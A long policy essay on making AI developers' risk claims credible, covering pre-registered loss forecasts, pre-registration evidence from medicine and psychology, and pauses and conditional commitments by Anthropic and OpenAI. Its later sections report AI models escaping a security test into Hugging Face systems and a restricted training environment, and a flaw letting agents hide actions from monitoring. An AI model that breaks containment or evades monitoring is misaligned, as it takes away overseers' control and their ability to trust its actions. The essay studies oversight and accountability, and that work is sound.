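The figure of 2.252 comes from a post by Percy Liang, one of Marin's founders, preserved in Liang (2026), *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*. Hall (2026), *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, gives the accuracy of the Delphi and 129-billion-parameter forecasts. A 1% error in loss is larger than it sounds. If 1.7 of that 2.252 can never be removed, and the rest shrinks in inverse proportion to computing power raised to the power 0.15, then lowering the loss by 1% would take about a third more computing power. Marin's forecasts are still impressive, but a developer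 that promised accuracy "within 1%" would be leaving itself a fair amount of room for error.

Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public prediction of how Marin's largest model would score on Paloma, a benchmark of how well models predict many kinds of text. The prediction was based on training runs 300 times smaller. Open Athena called it a lower bound on performance because the team would keep improving the model during training, and Dial's chart of the run marks a change in the mix of training data. In early September, Hall wrote that the run was matching its predictions. Training on the main body of text finished on 5 November.

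A lower bound can fail only if the model does worse than expected. A danger claim would need an upper bound, since the public mostly needs to know if a model is more capable than its developer predicted. Mid-run improvements also make the results harder to interpret, because a score above the forecast could come from the improvements or from a poor forecast. Registering a new forecast at each change, and keeping the old one, would separate the two.

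Marin has much less to lose from openness than OpenAI or Anthropic, because it already publishes its data and methods. But the larger companies probably already have the forecasts. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi note in *Conformalized Scaling Laws* that such forecasts routinely guide decisions costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Sealing one would take a few minutes and tell competitors almost nothing. In a simulation, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also found that the standard confidence intervals around these forecasts are too narrow for models much larger than those already trained, so a developer that registers a range should make it wider than the usual formula suggests.

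### Average scores and particular dangers

None of Marin's published results in the table is a risk claim. Loss is an average over trillions of small predictions, so forecasting errors on different kinds of text can cancel out. Dangerous abilities depend on much narrower sets of skills, and even ordinary test scores are harder to predict than loss.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces part of the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probability that models put on wrong answers. For example, a small model might give the right answer a probability of 10% and the most likely wrong answer 8%, while a larger model might give them 20% and 22%. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer but gets the question wrong, so a forecast of the loss alone would not predict the error.

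Some researchers are more optimistic about predicting benchmark performance. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that a simple curve could predict accuracy on several popular benchmarks directly from the training budget when the ratio of training text to model size was fixed. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 2.04%, compared with 3.29% for a standard curve. However, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites Lourie and colleagues' finding that many curves for individual tasks fail to predict the performance of larger models.

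These findings are compatible, because a small average error can hide large errors on individual tasks. If a forecast is off by one percentage point on 64 tasks and by 35 points on two others, the average error is still about two points. If one of those two tasks tests hacking ability, the forecast is dangerously wrong about the risk even though it is very accurate on average.

Mythos Preview shows how large such a surprise can be. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 try several hundred times to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and it succeeded twice. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Opus 4.6 never took complete control of a program, while Mythos Preview did so on ten fully patched targets. Carlini and colleagues write that they didn't explicitly train the model to have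 these abilities, and attribute them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

Steady progress can produce a jump like this. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of an exploit right. At 75% reliability per step, it succeeds in 0.3% of attempts. At 85% it succeeds in 4%, and at 95% in 36%. A developer that looked only at finished exploits would see little progress until per-step reliability approached 95%, and two successes in several hundred attempts are too few to fit a curve to. OpenAI had the same difficulty with HumanEval and left out the problems its smaller models almost never solved.

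For dangerous abilities, a developer could register predictions for the individual steps of a task, where weaker models already succeed often enough to measure. It could also test partly trained versions of the model and register a dated update after each test. Neither approach would have guaranteed a good forecast of Mythos Preview, because the steps may not be independent and a model can find a method that its testers never listed. The developer therefore has to plan for results it thinks are unlikely. If it registers a 10% chance of a "high" rating, it needs vetted security teams and access controls ready before testing starts.

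## What pre-registration changed in medicine and psychology

AI developers have registered too few predictions for anyone to measure whether registration makes them more honest. Medicine and psychology have a much longer record. Clinical trial registries began in the 1960s to help doctors recruit patients, and were only later used to counter researchers' habit of leaving failed studies unpublished (Maziarz, 2026, *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*).

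Pre-registration covers arrangements that work quite differently. The simplest is a dated record of a study's plan, which lets outsiders compare the plan with the published report. This record has done little by itself, at least in psychology and economics. Some journals also accept a study before its results exist, so researchers don't need a striking finding to get published. For many clinical trials, US law requires researchers to publish their results and allows fines if they don't.

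### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found that the treatment improved the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. A 1997 law had created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers declare their main outcome in advance. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were registered before publication.

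A heart trial measures many outcomes, and a useless drug will sometimes look good on one of them by luck. Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the data can pick that one. Of the 25 registered trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the declared main outcome. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that without registration, the later trials might have reported about as many successes as the earlier ones.

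The change was smaller for deaths, which are harder to redefine than other outcomes. Five of the earlier trials and at most one of the later ones found that treatment reduced deaths from all causes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The smaller change fits the idea that registration mainly stopped researchers from choosing among flexible outcomes, though many of the early trials were too small to detect an effect on deaths.

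Registration and date coincide exactly in this sample, so anything else that changed around 2000 would fit the data equally well. Two changes in the mix of trials, however, explain little of the drop in successes. Eight of the later trials tested hormones, vitamins or omega-3 fats, but without those eight the later success rate is still only 2 in 17. The earlier trials also relied more on indirect measures, such as the thickness of an artery wall, but among trials whose main outcome was death, a heart attack or a similar event, successes still fell from 7 in 14 to 1 in 21.

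Better trial methods don't easily explain the drop in positive results either. Kaplan and Irvin argue that more precise trials should detect more real benefits, although stricter methods can also remove false ones. Researchers also didn't switch to tougher comparisons, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. But Kaplan and Irvin could not rule out that improvements in ordinary heart care had left new treatments with less to add. The institute also became directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, and it may have chosen questions whose answers were more uncertain.

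Timing also limits what registration could have done. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000. One part of a large blood pressure trial started in 1993 and reported in 2000, so its researchers registered it after most of the work was done. Registration could still have stopped them from changing the main outcome after seeing the results, but it can't have shaped the design. Kaplan and Irvin make no causal claim. Registration probably caused some of the fall, but we can't tell how much from their data.

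### Studies accepted before their results exist

In a registered report, a journal sends the research question, methods and analysis plan to reviewers before the researchers collect their data. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results. Chambers and Tzavella (2021) date the proposal for this format to 2012 and say its purpose is to have science evaluated without knowledge of the outcome. *Registered reports* by Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019) traces a prototype to the *European Journal of Parapsychology* in the mid-1970s. Their comparison of registered and ordinary papers over 17 years in that one journal gave circumstantial evidence that the method reduced questionable practices.

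*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared all 71 registered reports published in psychology by November 2018 with 152 ordinary papers. The ordinary papers were a random sample of those found by searching 633 journals for variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis". The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

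The 96% success rate is too high to come from good guesses alone. Even if every hypothesis were true and every study had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, a common target in study design, only 80% of the results would be positive. If each study also has a 5% chance of finding an effect that isn't there, a 44% success rate implies that about half of the hypotheses were true, which seems far more believable.

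Researchers may still have saved their riskier hypotheses for registered reports, because a negative result would get published there. The gap was nearly as large when Scheel and colleagues left out direct replications, which are common among registered reports and often test results that people already doubt. Better methods could explain some of the remaining gap. According to *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 reviewers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers and rated the registered reports much more rigorous and no less novel. Part of that rigour may come from reviewers improving the plan before the study starts, which is a benefit of the format unrelated to honesty.

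### A dated plan without a promise to publish

In most pre-registered psychology studies, the researchers lodge a plan and journals decide whether to publish after seeing the results, unlike with registered reports. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 such studies with 193 similar studies from the same years that were not pre-registered. All the pre-registered studies had earned a journal badge or a $1,000 prize for pre-registration. The shares of positive results were almost identical, at 69% and 68%. Two earlier comparisons, by Schäfer and Schwarz and by Toth and colleagues, had found fewer positive results in pre-registered studies, but they mixed registered reports with ordinary pre-registration.

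| Studies compared | Positive results, registered | Positive results, comparison group | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large heart trials, after and before 2000 | 8% | 57% | Kaplan and Irvin |
| Psychology, registered reports only | 44% | 96% | Scheel and colleagues |
| Psychology, both kinds of registration | 64% | 79% | Schäfer and Schwarz |
| Psychology, both kinds of registration | 48% | 66% | Toth and colleagues |
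| Psychology, ordinary pre-registration only | 69% | 68% | Van den Akker and colleagues |

The pattern suggests that the promise to publish matters more than the dated plan. However, the studies counted positive results differently. Van den Akker and colleagues point out that Scheel's team counted partial support for a hypothesis as positive, which raises the 96%. Their own method could hide a real difference between registered and unregistered studies. For registered studies, they counted only planned hypotheses whose results appeared in the paper, so leaving out a failed hypothesis didn't lower the score. For unregistered studies, they counted nearly every test in the results section, including minor ones more likely to fail. Their 99% interval for the registered studies is also wide, from about 55% to 79%.

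The registered studies did differ in other ways. Their median sample was 216 people, compared with 116 for unregistered studies, and 55% included a calculation of the sample size needed, compared with 23%. Other researchers cited them more often, and they took no longer to get through review. Researchers who choose to register may already be more careful, so registration may not have caused these differences.

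The plan also constrains researchers only if they follow it. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, which van den Akker and colleagues presented at a 2025 congress, compared 300 plans with the papers that followed, all of which had received a badge or a prize for pre-registration. It found inconsistencies in six important elements, including how the researchers measured their variables, which statistical model they used and what they counted as a positive finding. The researchers often failed to report and explain these changes.

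Economists have found much the same. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, checked 15,992 test results from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals for signs of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one looks statistically significant. Registration alone did not appear to reduce p-hacking, and many registrations had no analysis plan or too little detail to restrict anyone. Trials that also had a detailed analysis plan showed fewer signs of p-hacking. Maziarz goes further and argues that registration does not change researchers' incentives, because a scientist who needs a novel, positive result to get a job still needs one after filing a plan.

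### Switched outcomes and the journals that printed them

Medicine has better registries than psychology and stricter rules about using them, but medical researchers also depart from their plans. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) compared the reports of all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 with the plans researchers had filed before each trial began. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, reporting guidelines that let researchers change an outcome as long as they disclose the change.

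In 58 of the 67 trials (87%), the researchers made at least one undeclared change to the planned outcomes. Across all 67 trials, they correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes they had planned and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new, more than five per trial. The count gives every undeclared change equal weight, and many of them probably made no difference to patients. But Goldacre and colleagues also cite an earlier review in which eight studies examined whether switching outcomes helped researchers report significant results, and it did in half the trials.

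The team sent a short factual letter to the journal about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23.

| Journal | Trials checked | Main outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 (online only) |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

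The two journals that rejected every letter had the best record on main outcomes, so refusing corrections doesn't show that a journal was careless with the trials. Their reasons for refusing were weaker than their record. *JAMA* treated mismatches with the registry as a problem for the registry's managers. The *New England Journal* replied that any interested reader could compare the documents, but trained researchers needed between one and seven hours per trial to do so. Both journals said they lacked space for every planned outcome, yet they printed unplanned ones. Editors at *Annals* wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", but under CONSORT, researchers need only disclose changes.

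Six weeks at five journals is a small sample, and with only three trials from the *BMJ* and five from *Annals*, a single trial could change either journal's percentage a good deal. But the project showed that these journals didn't reliably check the plans, or correct the record when someone else checked, even though they had publicly supported honest reporting and had the plans available.

### A fine that nobody collects

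Since January 2018, clear US rules have required many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completion. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine the organisation responsible more than $10,000 a day for each late trial. At the 2019 rate of $12,103, a year's delay could cost $4.4 million.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, examined all 4,209 trials they could identify as due to report results by September 2019. Researchers had reported results on time for 41% of the trials, and either on time or late for 64%. The US government's own trials did worst, with 31% reported on time. The overall rate of on-time reporting had stopped improving in July 2018. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines, but they found no record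 that it had collected any.

Enforcement has increased only slightly since then. By April 2026, the FDA had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. Most recipients of a warning may have published their results, or the agency may have let the matter drop. A July copy of the FDA's table of notices shows no fine against any of the eight. The agency sent two more notices in October, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026). When campaigners petitioned for fines, the agency agreed to publish its warnings but refused to impose penalties, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

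In March 2026, the FDA reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers to post results for more than 3,000 trials. It reported that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the rules had no posted results (FDA, 2026). That is somewhat better than the 36% missing in 2019, but the two counts define the trials differently.

Anyone can see in the registry which trials are late, so the chance of detection is close to 100%. The penalty is large enough to matter to most sponsors, but it deters very little because the regulator doesn't collect it. The usual reasoning about stakes overlooks enforcement. In the condition for a stake worked out earlier, d therefore has to be the chance that someone detects a false claim and also makes the developer pay. The FDA hasn't tried fines, so nobody has shown how well they would work here.

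### Defining the outcome of a safety test

These lessons apply to AI developers only if a safety test has a well-defined outcome. A heart trial can record whether each patient is alive on a given date, but a model's score on a hacking test depends on the number of attempts, the tools and the version of the model. If a developer registers only "success rate on the test" and can later choose among three options for the number of attempts, four sets of tools and five versions, it has 60 possible outcomes to choose from. Evidence from economics suggests that such a registration would achieve almost nothing.

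Medicine has the same trouble with its less clear-cut outcomes. In one hepatitis C trial, the researchers planned to report whether the virus was undetectable four weeks after treatment ended. The *New England Journal* told reporters that the paper contained this result, but its editors were looking at the result from the fourth week of treatment. A detailed plan for an AI test can prevent this confusion, so the condition can hold for a specific score, though not for a claim that a model is safe in general.

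A small, careless test often misses a real effect. This hurts drug researchers, who usually want to find an effect, but it helps a developer testing for danger, who usually wants to find nothing. If a model can carry out an attack in 1% of attempts, a test with 116 attempts has a 31% chance of producing no successes, and a test with 216 attempts has an 11% chance. Those are the median sample sizes of van den Akker's unregistered and registered studies, respectively. If registration does lead people to run larger tests, that modest benefit would be worth more in AI safety than in psychology.

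### Comparing the plan with the report

Checking developers' risk claims would take a manageable amount of work. At four hours each, checking the 67 trials in COMPare would have taken about 270 hours, and frontier developers release far fewer major models in a year than medical journals publish trials. Access is the harder problem. Goldacre's team worked from public documents, whereas METR could review Anthropic's research speed only because the company allowed it. Unlike Anthropic's changelog, ClinicalTrials.gov also keeps the earlier wording of each entry, so a reader can see which outcomes a researcher named before the trial.

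A reviewer who finds a mismatch also needs somewhere to publish it. Medical journals are separate from the researchers whose papers they print, yet they rejected most of COMPare's letters. COMPare got around this by posting all its letters and data on its own website. A developer publishes its own risk reports and has more reason than a journal to leave an error uncorrected. A reviewer of AI tests would need the right to publish findings independently, agreed before the review begins.

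### Withholding a bad result

Trial registries let outsiders see which trials have not reported results. DeVito and colleagues could count 1,523 such trials because each was listed in the registry without results. Nobody can make the same count for AI safety tests, because no public list shows which tests developers planned. Even a basic register would help. If a developer listed ten tests and published results for seven, outsiders could ask about the other three.

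Pre-registration commitments from an AI developer would depend on the developer listing every test, and many researchers don't manage that even in medicine. Among 1,091 trials linked to seven California universities and completed between 2014 and 2017, researchers registered only 64% in advance, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. Large drug trials are also hard to hide because they involve thousands of patients and a public funder, whereas a developer can run an automated test overnight and delete the result.

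Registered reports work partly because researchers want journals to publish their work. A developer can publish its results without a journal, so the nearest equivalent is a contract with an outside evaluator. The two sides would agree on the test before anyone runs it, and the evaluator would publish the result whatever it was. A veto like the one Anthropic held over METR's October review would defeat the purpose. Customers or regulators might give developers a reason to sign such contracts by giving weight only to tests run under them.

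A legal duty to publish might work better for frontier developers than it has for clinical research as a whole, because frontier developers are few, large and well staffed. In clinical research, companies had about three times the odds of universities and other non-industry sponsors of reporting on time, after adjustment for other differences, and the sponsors with the most registered trials had about twelve times the odds of the smallest. But once a company's trial was overdue, it was more likely than other trials to stay unreported, so large organisations seem to be good at meeting a reporting deadline when they intend to.

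### Control over the system being tested

The comparison with medicine is weakest where the thing being tested can change. A drug stays the same throughout a trial, but a developer can alter its model at any time. A drug company can choose which patients to enrol and what dose to give, but it can't change how a heart responds to the drug. If a model scores above a danger threshold, the developer can train it to refuse the tested tasks and then test it again. The new score may be accurate for the test but badly misleading about everything else the model can do.

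Pre-registration can make AI evaluations less accurate if it reveals the exact tasks. A developer that knows them in advance can prepare its model for them, either deliberately or because test questions end up in the training data. Medical trials can publish detailed plans early without this problem, because patients can't use the plan to improve their results. A plan for an AI evaluation therefore has to specify the method but keep the tasks secret from the developer, so someone else must write them. An outside laboratory could publish how it will choose and score the tasks, along with a hash that lets others check later that the tasks weren't changed, and then run them on the version of the model that customers will use.

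## Pledges, pauses and conditional promises

A developer that registers a safety test has promised to publish the result, but it may do nothing if the result is bad. Its risk claims are easier to believe if it acts as though they were true. A developer that calls its next model dangerous can hold the model back. One that says it will stay safe can make an if-then commitment, which is a promise to stop if a model reaches a stated capability threshold. It can also promise to slow down if its competitors do.

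| Type of conduct | What makes it costly | How the developer can escape the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Giving something up now | Lost sales, idle chips, a smaller lead | Give up something it would have lost anyway |
| If-then commitment | A late or cancelled model, if one crosses the threshold | Decide that no model has crossed it, or rewrite the promise |
| Promise that depends on competitors | The same loss, but only if the competitors meet the condition | Say that the competitors haven't met it |

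### Holding back the first Claude

Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but it didn't release Claude until March 2023. CSET read this as a costly signal, because Anthropic accepted a possible loss of revenue to avoid hurrying the rest of the industry.

That loss is hard to estimate. In the summer of 2022 nobody knew that chatbots would sell so well, though ChatGPT's later success makes the delay look very expensive. What we can infer about Anthropic from the delay depends on what the company expected to lose when it made the decision. Anthropic was also a young company and may have needed the extra months to get a product ready.

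Most of what outsiders learned about Anthropic's decision to delay Claude came from the company itself, after ChatGPT had come out. That was too late to persuade OpenAI to wait, though it could still improve Anthropic's reputation. Anthropic would have given up as much by delaying a harmless model as a dangerous one, so the delay is much better evidence about the company's character than about the model's risks.

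It is also old evidence, and Anthropic now competes for the lead. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes accepts a near-term disadvantage to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. At other times, he adds, circumstances dictate its choices in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

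### Promises that depend on a threshold

A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research organisation, gives an example of an if-then commitment about weapons. The developer names an ability that would trigger the promise, such as guiding a malicious novice through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. If a model has that ability, the developer may release it only in a form that reliably withholds such advice from determined users. The developer must also protect the model's weights, because a thief who copied these numbers could run the model and remove its training to refuse. A developer that can't do both shouldn't release the model or even store it. In practice, it would have to pause development when a model came close to the threshold.

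People who disagree about timelines can accept the same conditional promise to add safeguards once a model has a certain ability. Those who expect the ability next year can expect the safeguards then, while those who think it will never arrive give up little beyond the cost of testing.

The same feature could make the promise a good signal for safety claims. Suppose stopping would cost a developer $5 billion, and the developer says its models will stay far below the threshold. If it believes its own claim and puts the chance of crossing at 5%, the promise has an expected cost of $250 million. If it privately puts the chance at 60%, the expected cost is $3 billion. If being believed is worth $1 billion to the developer, it gains from making the promise only if it is sincere.

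That result assumes both developers expect to keep their word. If each thinks there is only a 20% chance that it would have to stop after crossing the threshold, the expected costs fall to $50 million and $600 million. Both are below $1 billion, so both developers make the promise and outsiders learn nothing from it.

Developers have several ways to avoid stopping. The simplest is to test half-heartedly, so that the model never appears to cross the threshold. The primer recommends acting when tests suggest that the ability is near, because most tests are easier than the real task and a model can do better with different prompts or tools. A developer may also leave itself a choice of response. Under Google DeepMind's early framework, if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would put development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise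 tests. The company could also choose the safeguards case by case. OpenAI's framework at the time was firmer, and ruled out further development of any model still rated "critical" after safeguards.

### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

According to the Carnegie Endowment, Anthropic's early Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause both release and development as needed to keep its safeguards in step with its models. From October 2024, however, the policy allowed for Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures.

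On 24 February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which kept its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons but dropped the automatic promise to pause. The new version requires a delay only if Anthropic considers the risk serious and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. For much of its other safety work, Anthropic now publishes goals and grades its own progress. Missing a goal may embarrass the company but doesn't require it to hold back a model.

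Anthropic has a duty to delay only if no competitor is close behind, and Anthropic itself judges whether one is. Amodei says American companies are usually a few months apart. If that gap counts as close, the duty would almost never apply, however dangerous the models became.

Anthropic's reason is a collective-action problem, in which each company would prefer that everybody slowed down but loses by doing so alone. According to a Fudan University summary of a later Anthropic report, a laboratory that stops while its competitors continue falls behind technically and commercially without making the world safer. Anthropic therefore proposed a joint pause by leading laboratories in several countries, with effective verification. The company gave few specifics but pointed to arms-control agreements on nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could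 soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the standard model of developers' choice between slowing down and racing. Suppose two developers each get 8 points if both slow down and 5 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 2 and the other gets 10. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 5 instead of 8.

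A promise to slow down if the other developer does can fix this, as long as each can see what the other is doing. Let v be the chance that one developer quickly catches the other cheating and goes back to racing. A developer that cheats gets 5 points if caught and 10 if not, or 10 − 5v on average. Keeping the agreement gets it 8 points, which is better than cheating only when v is above 0.4. If v is lower, the agreement collapses even though both sides want it.

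Anthropic's argument also depends on how much safer the world is with Anthropic in front. Commenting on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley gave the example of an about 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic builds the technology quickly and a 60% chance if another company does. With those numbers, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. But every developer can choose figures that favour itself. If they all sincerely believe they are the safest, they will all reach the same conclusion and keep racing.

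Critics reply that the old promise was valuable because it applied even when keeping it would hurt. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. If a promise lapses when a competitor gets close, it no longer applies when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic also made the change the same month it raised $30 billion, so lack of money didn't force it to. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's proposal for a joint pause was "a genuine call to slow down". He said Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

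Others think a pause by one side is useful because it might help bring about a joint one. Lifland thinks the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. In its argument, Anthropic considers only what a pause would achieve if nobody followed.

The collective-action problem is a good reason for Anthropic not to promise to stop regardless of what its competitors do, but a much weaker reason to let Anthropic judge when its own exception applies. Anthropic could define "close behind" as a specific number of months, name the public benchmarks that measure the lead, and let an outside evaluator decide whether the exception applies. Changing the policy openly was still better than keeping the old wording and ignoring it. But anyone assessing Anthropic's next promise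 must now consider that the company might withdraw it before keeping it requires a sacrifice.

A joint promise can also fail without anyone breaking it. If a developer will slow down only when five competitors all agree, and each has an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the condition is met 33% of the time. On average, the developer therefore gives up only a third as much as it would under an unconditional promise. If all six make the same promise and wait for someone else to act first, none of them has to slow down. In September 2026, Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with other companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Such an agreement would need a start date on which every signatory slows down unless an outsider finds that another has refused.

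### The White House commitments

In 2023, the White House obtained eight commitments from 15 AI companies, including promises to test their models for dangers, protect unreleased weights and report publicly on what their models can do. Apple joined the following year. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments, and nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept them.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. They searched for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

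The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, so the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged a little over 50%.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate document from the company, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments obliged companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security might keep the details from potential thieves. Some signatories also largely don't develop models, so they had few weights to protect.

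A high score doesn't show that a company kept its promises, either. Wang and colleagues relied on the companies' own documents and left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so a newspaper report of a broken promise would not have lowered a company's score. They also couldn't tell whether companies took these steps because of the commitments or would have taken them anyway.

The 54% therefore measures how much the companies documented. The study doesn't settle whether voluntary promises work, but it does show that the companies had little at stake. Eighteen months after the first companies signed, outsiders still couldn't tell a company that had secured its model weights from one that had done nothing, so neither could gain or lose much from what it did.

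Vague wording made this worse. One commitment was to "empowering trust and safety teams", which a company could claim to have done by hiring one person. The first seven companies' promises also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so, as worded, they did not apply to a company that stayed slightly behind the leader. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has met them, and that companies report after six months on what they did.

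### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI interrupted its training several times in 2026. In July, one of its models broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Axios, Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training.

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that some of the work had already resumed, but the largest planned run was still on hold (刘, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). Altman still expected to release a new model soon and said the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI said that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in its policy.

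According to 杨, in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, a "critical" rating requires safeguards during development, not only before release, so the pause may have been OpenAI's if-then commitment taking effect. But Altman said that no single event had decided it, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have paused without the policy. OpenAI's managers gave no estimate of how long the new safeguards would delay its models.

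TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes how an OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September through a gap in internet address filtering. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

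OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed, and the company also barred internet access during training.

OpenAI could hardly have failed its condition for resuming, because the condition was its own confidence, which outsiders can't check. It could have promised to resume once an outside team had made 500 serious attempts to break out and failed every time. If the attempts were independent and equally good, that result would put the true success rate below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. Future models might still find a better way to break out, but outsiders would know what OpenAI had to achieve and whether it had done so.

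On 28 September, three days before training resumed, OpenAI proposed a more general standard. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI called that "an aspirational north star".

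The public could check very little of this at the time. OpenAI didn't announce until 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, a delay twice as long as the pause. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research had published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. They had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Reuters doesn't mention any outside check of the repairs OpenAI made during the September pause.

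### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. Anthropic delayed it mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to projects such as alignment.

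Amodei said no incident caused the delay, which makes it better evidence of caution than OpenAI's September pause. Even a company that cared only about profit would stop training after a model escaped, because a second escape could bring lawsuits and new laws, but it would have less reason to stop before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic may still have had other motives. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, while pressure for new AI restrictions was building in Washington.

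The delay is also harder to verify than OpenAI's pause, because it postponed something that hadn't begun. Anthropic had not published a start date in November, so outsiders couldn't see it miss one. A reader of the post by StanislavKrym asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be using the time and chips to refine them, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that lying so publicly would be an "egregious move" and that somebody inside would expose it. Many employees must know the training schedule, so one of them could plausibly expose an outright lie. An exaggeration is less likely to be exposed, because schedules slip for ordinary reasons and few employees would know how much of the six weeks was due to safety.

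Chinese readers raised the same problem when OpenAI paused in August. Some wondered whether labs would learn to cite safety when a training run had gone badly, since outsiders can't tell a safety pause from a failed run.

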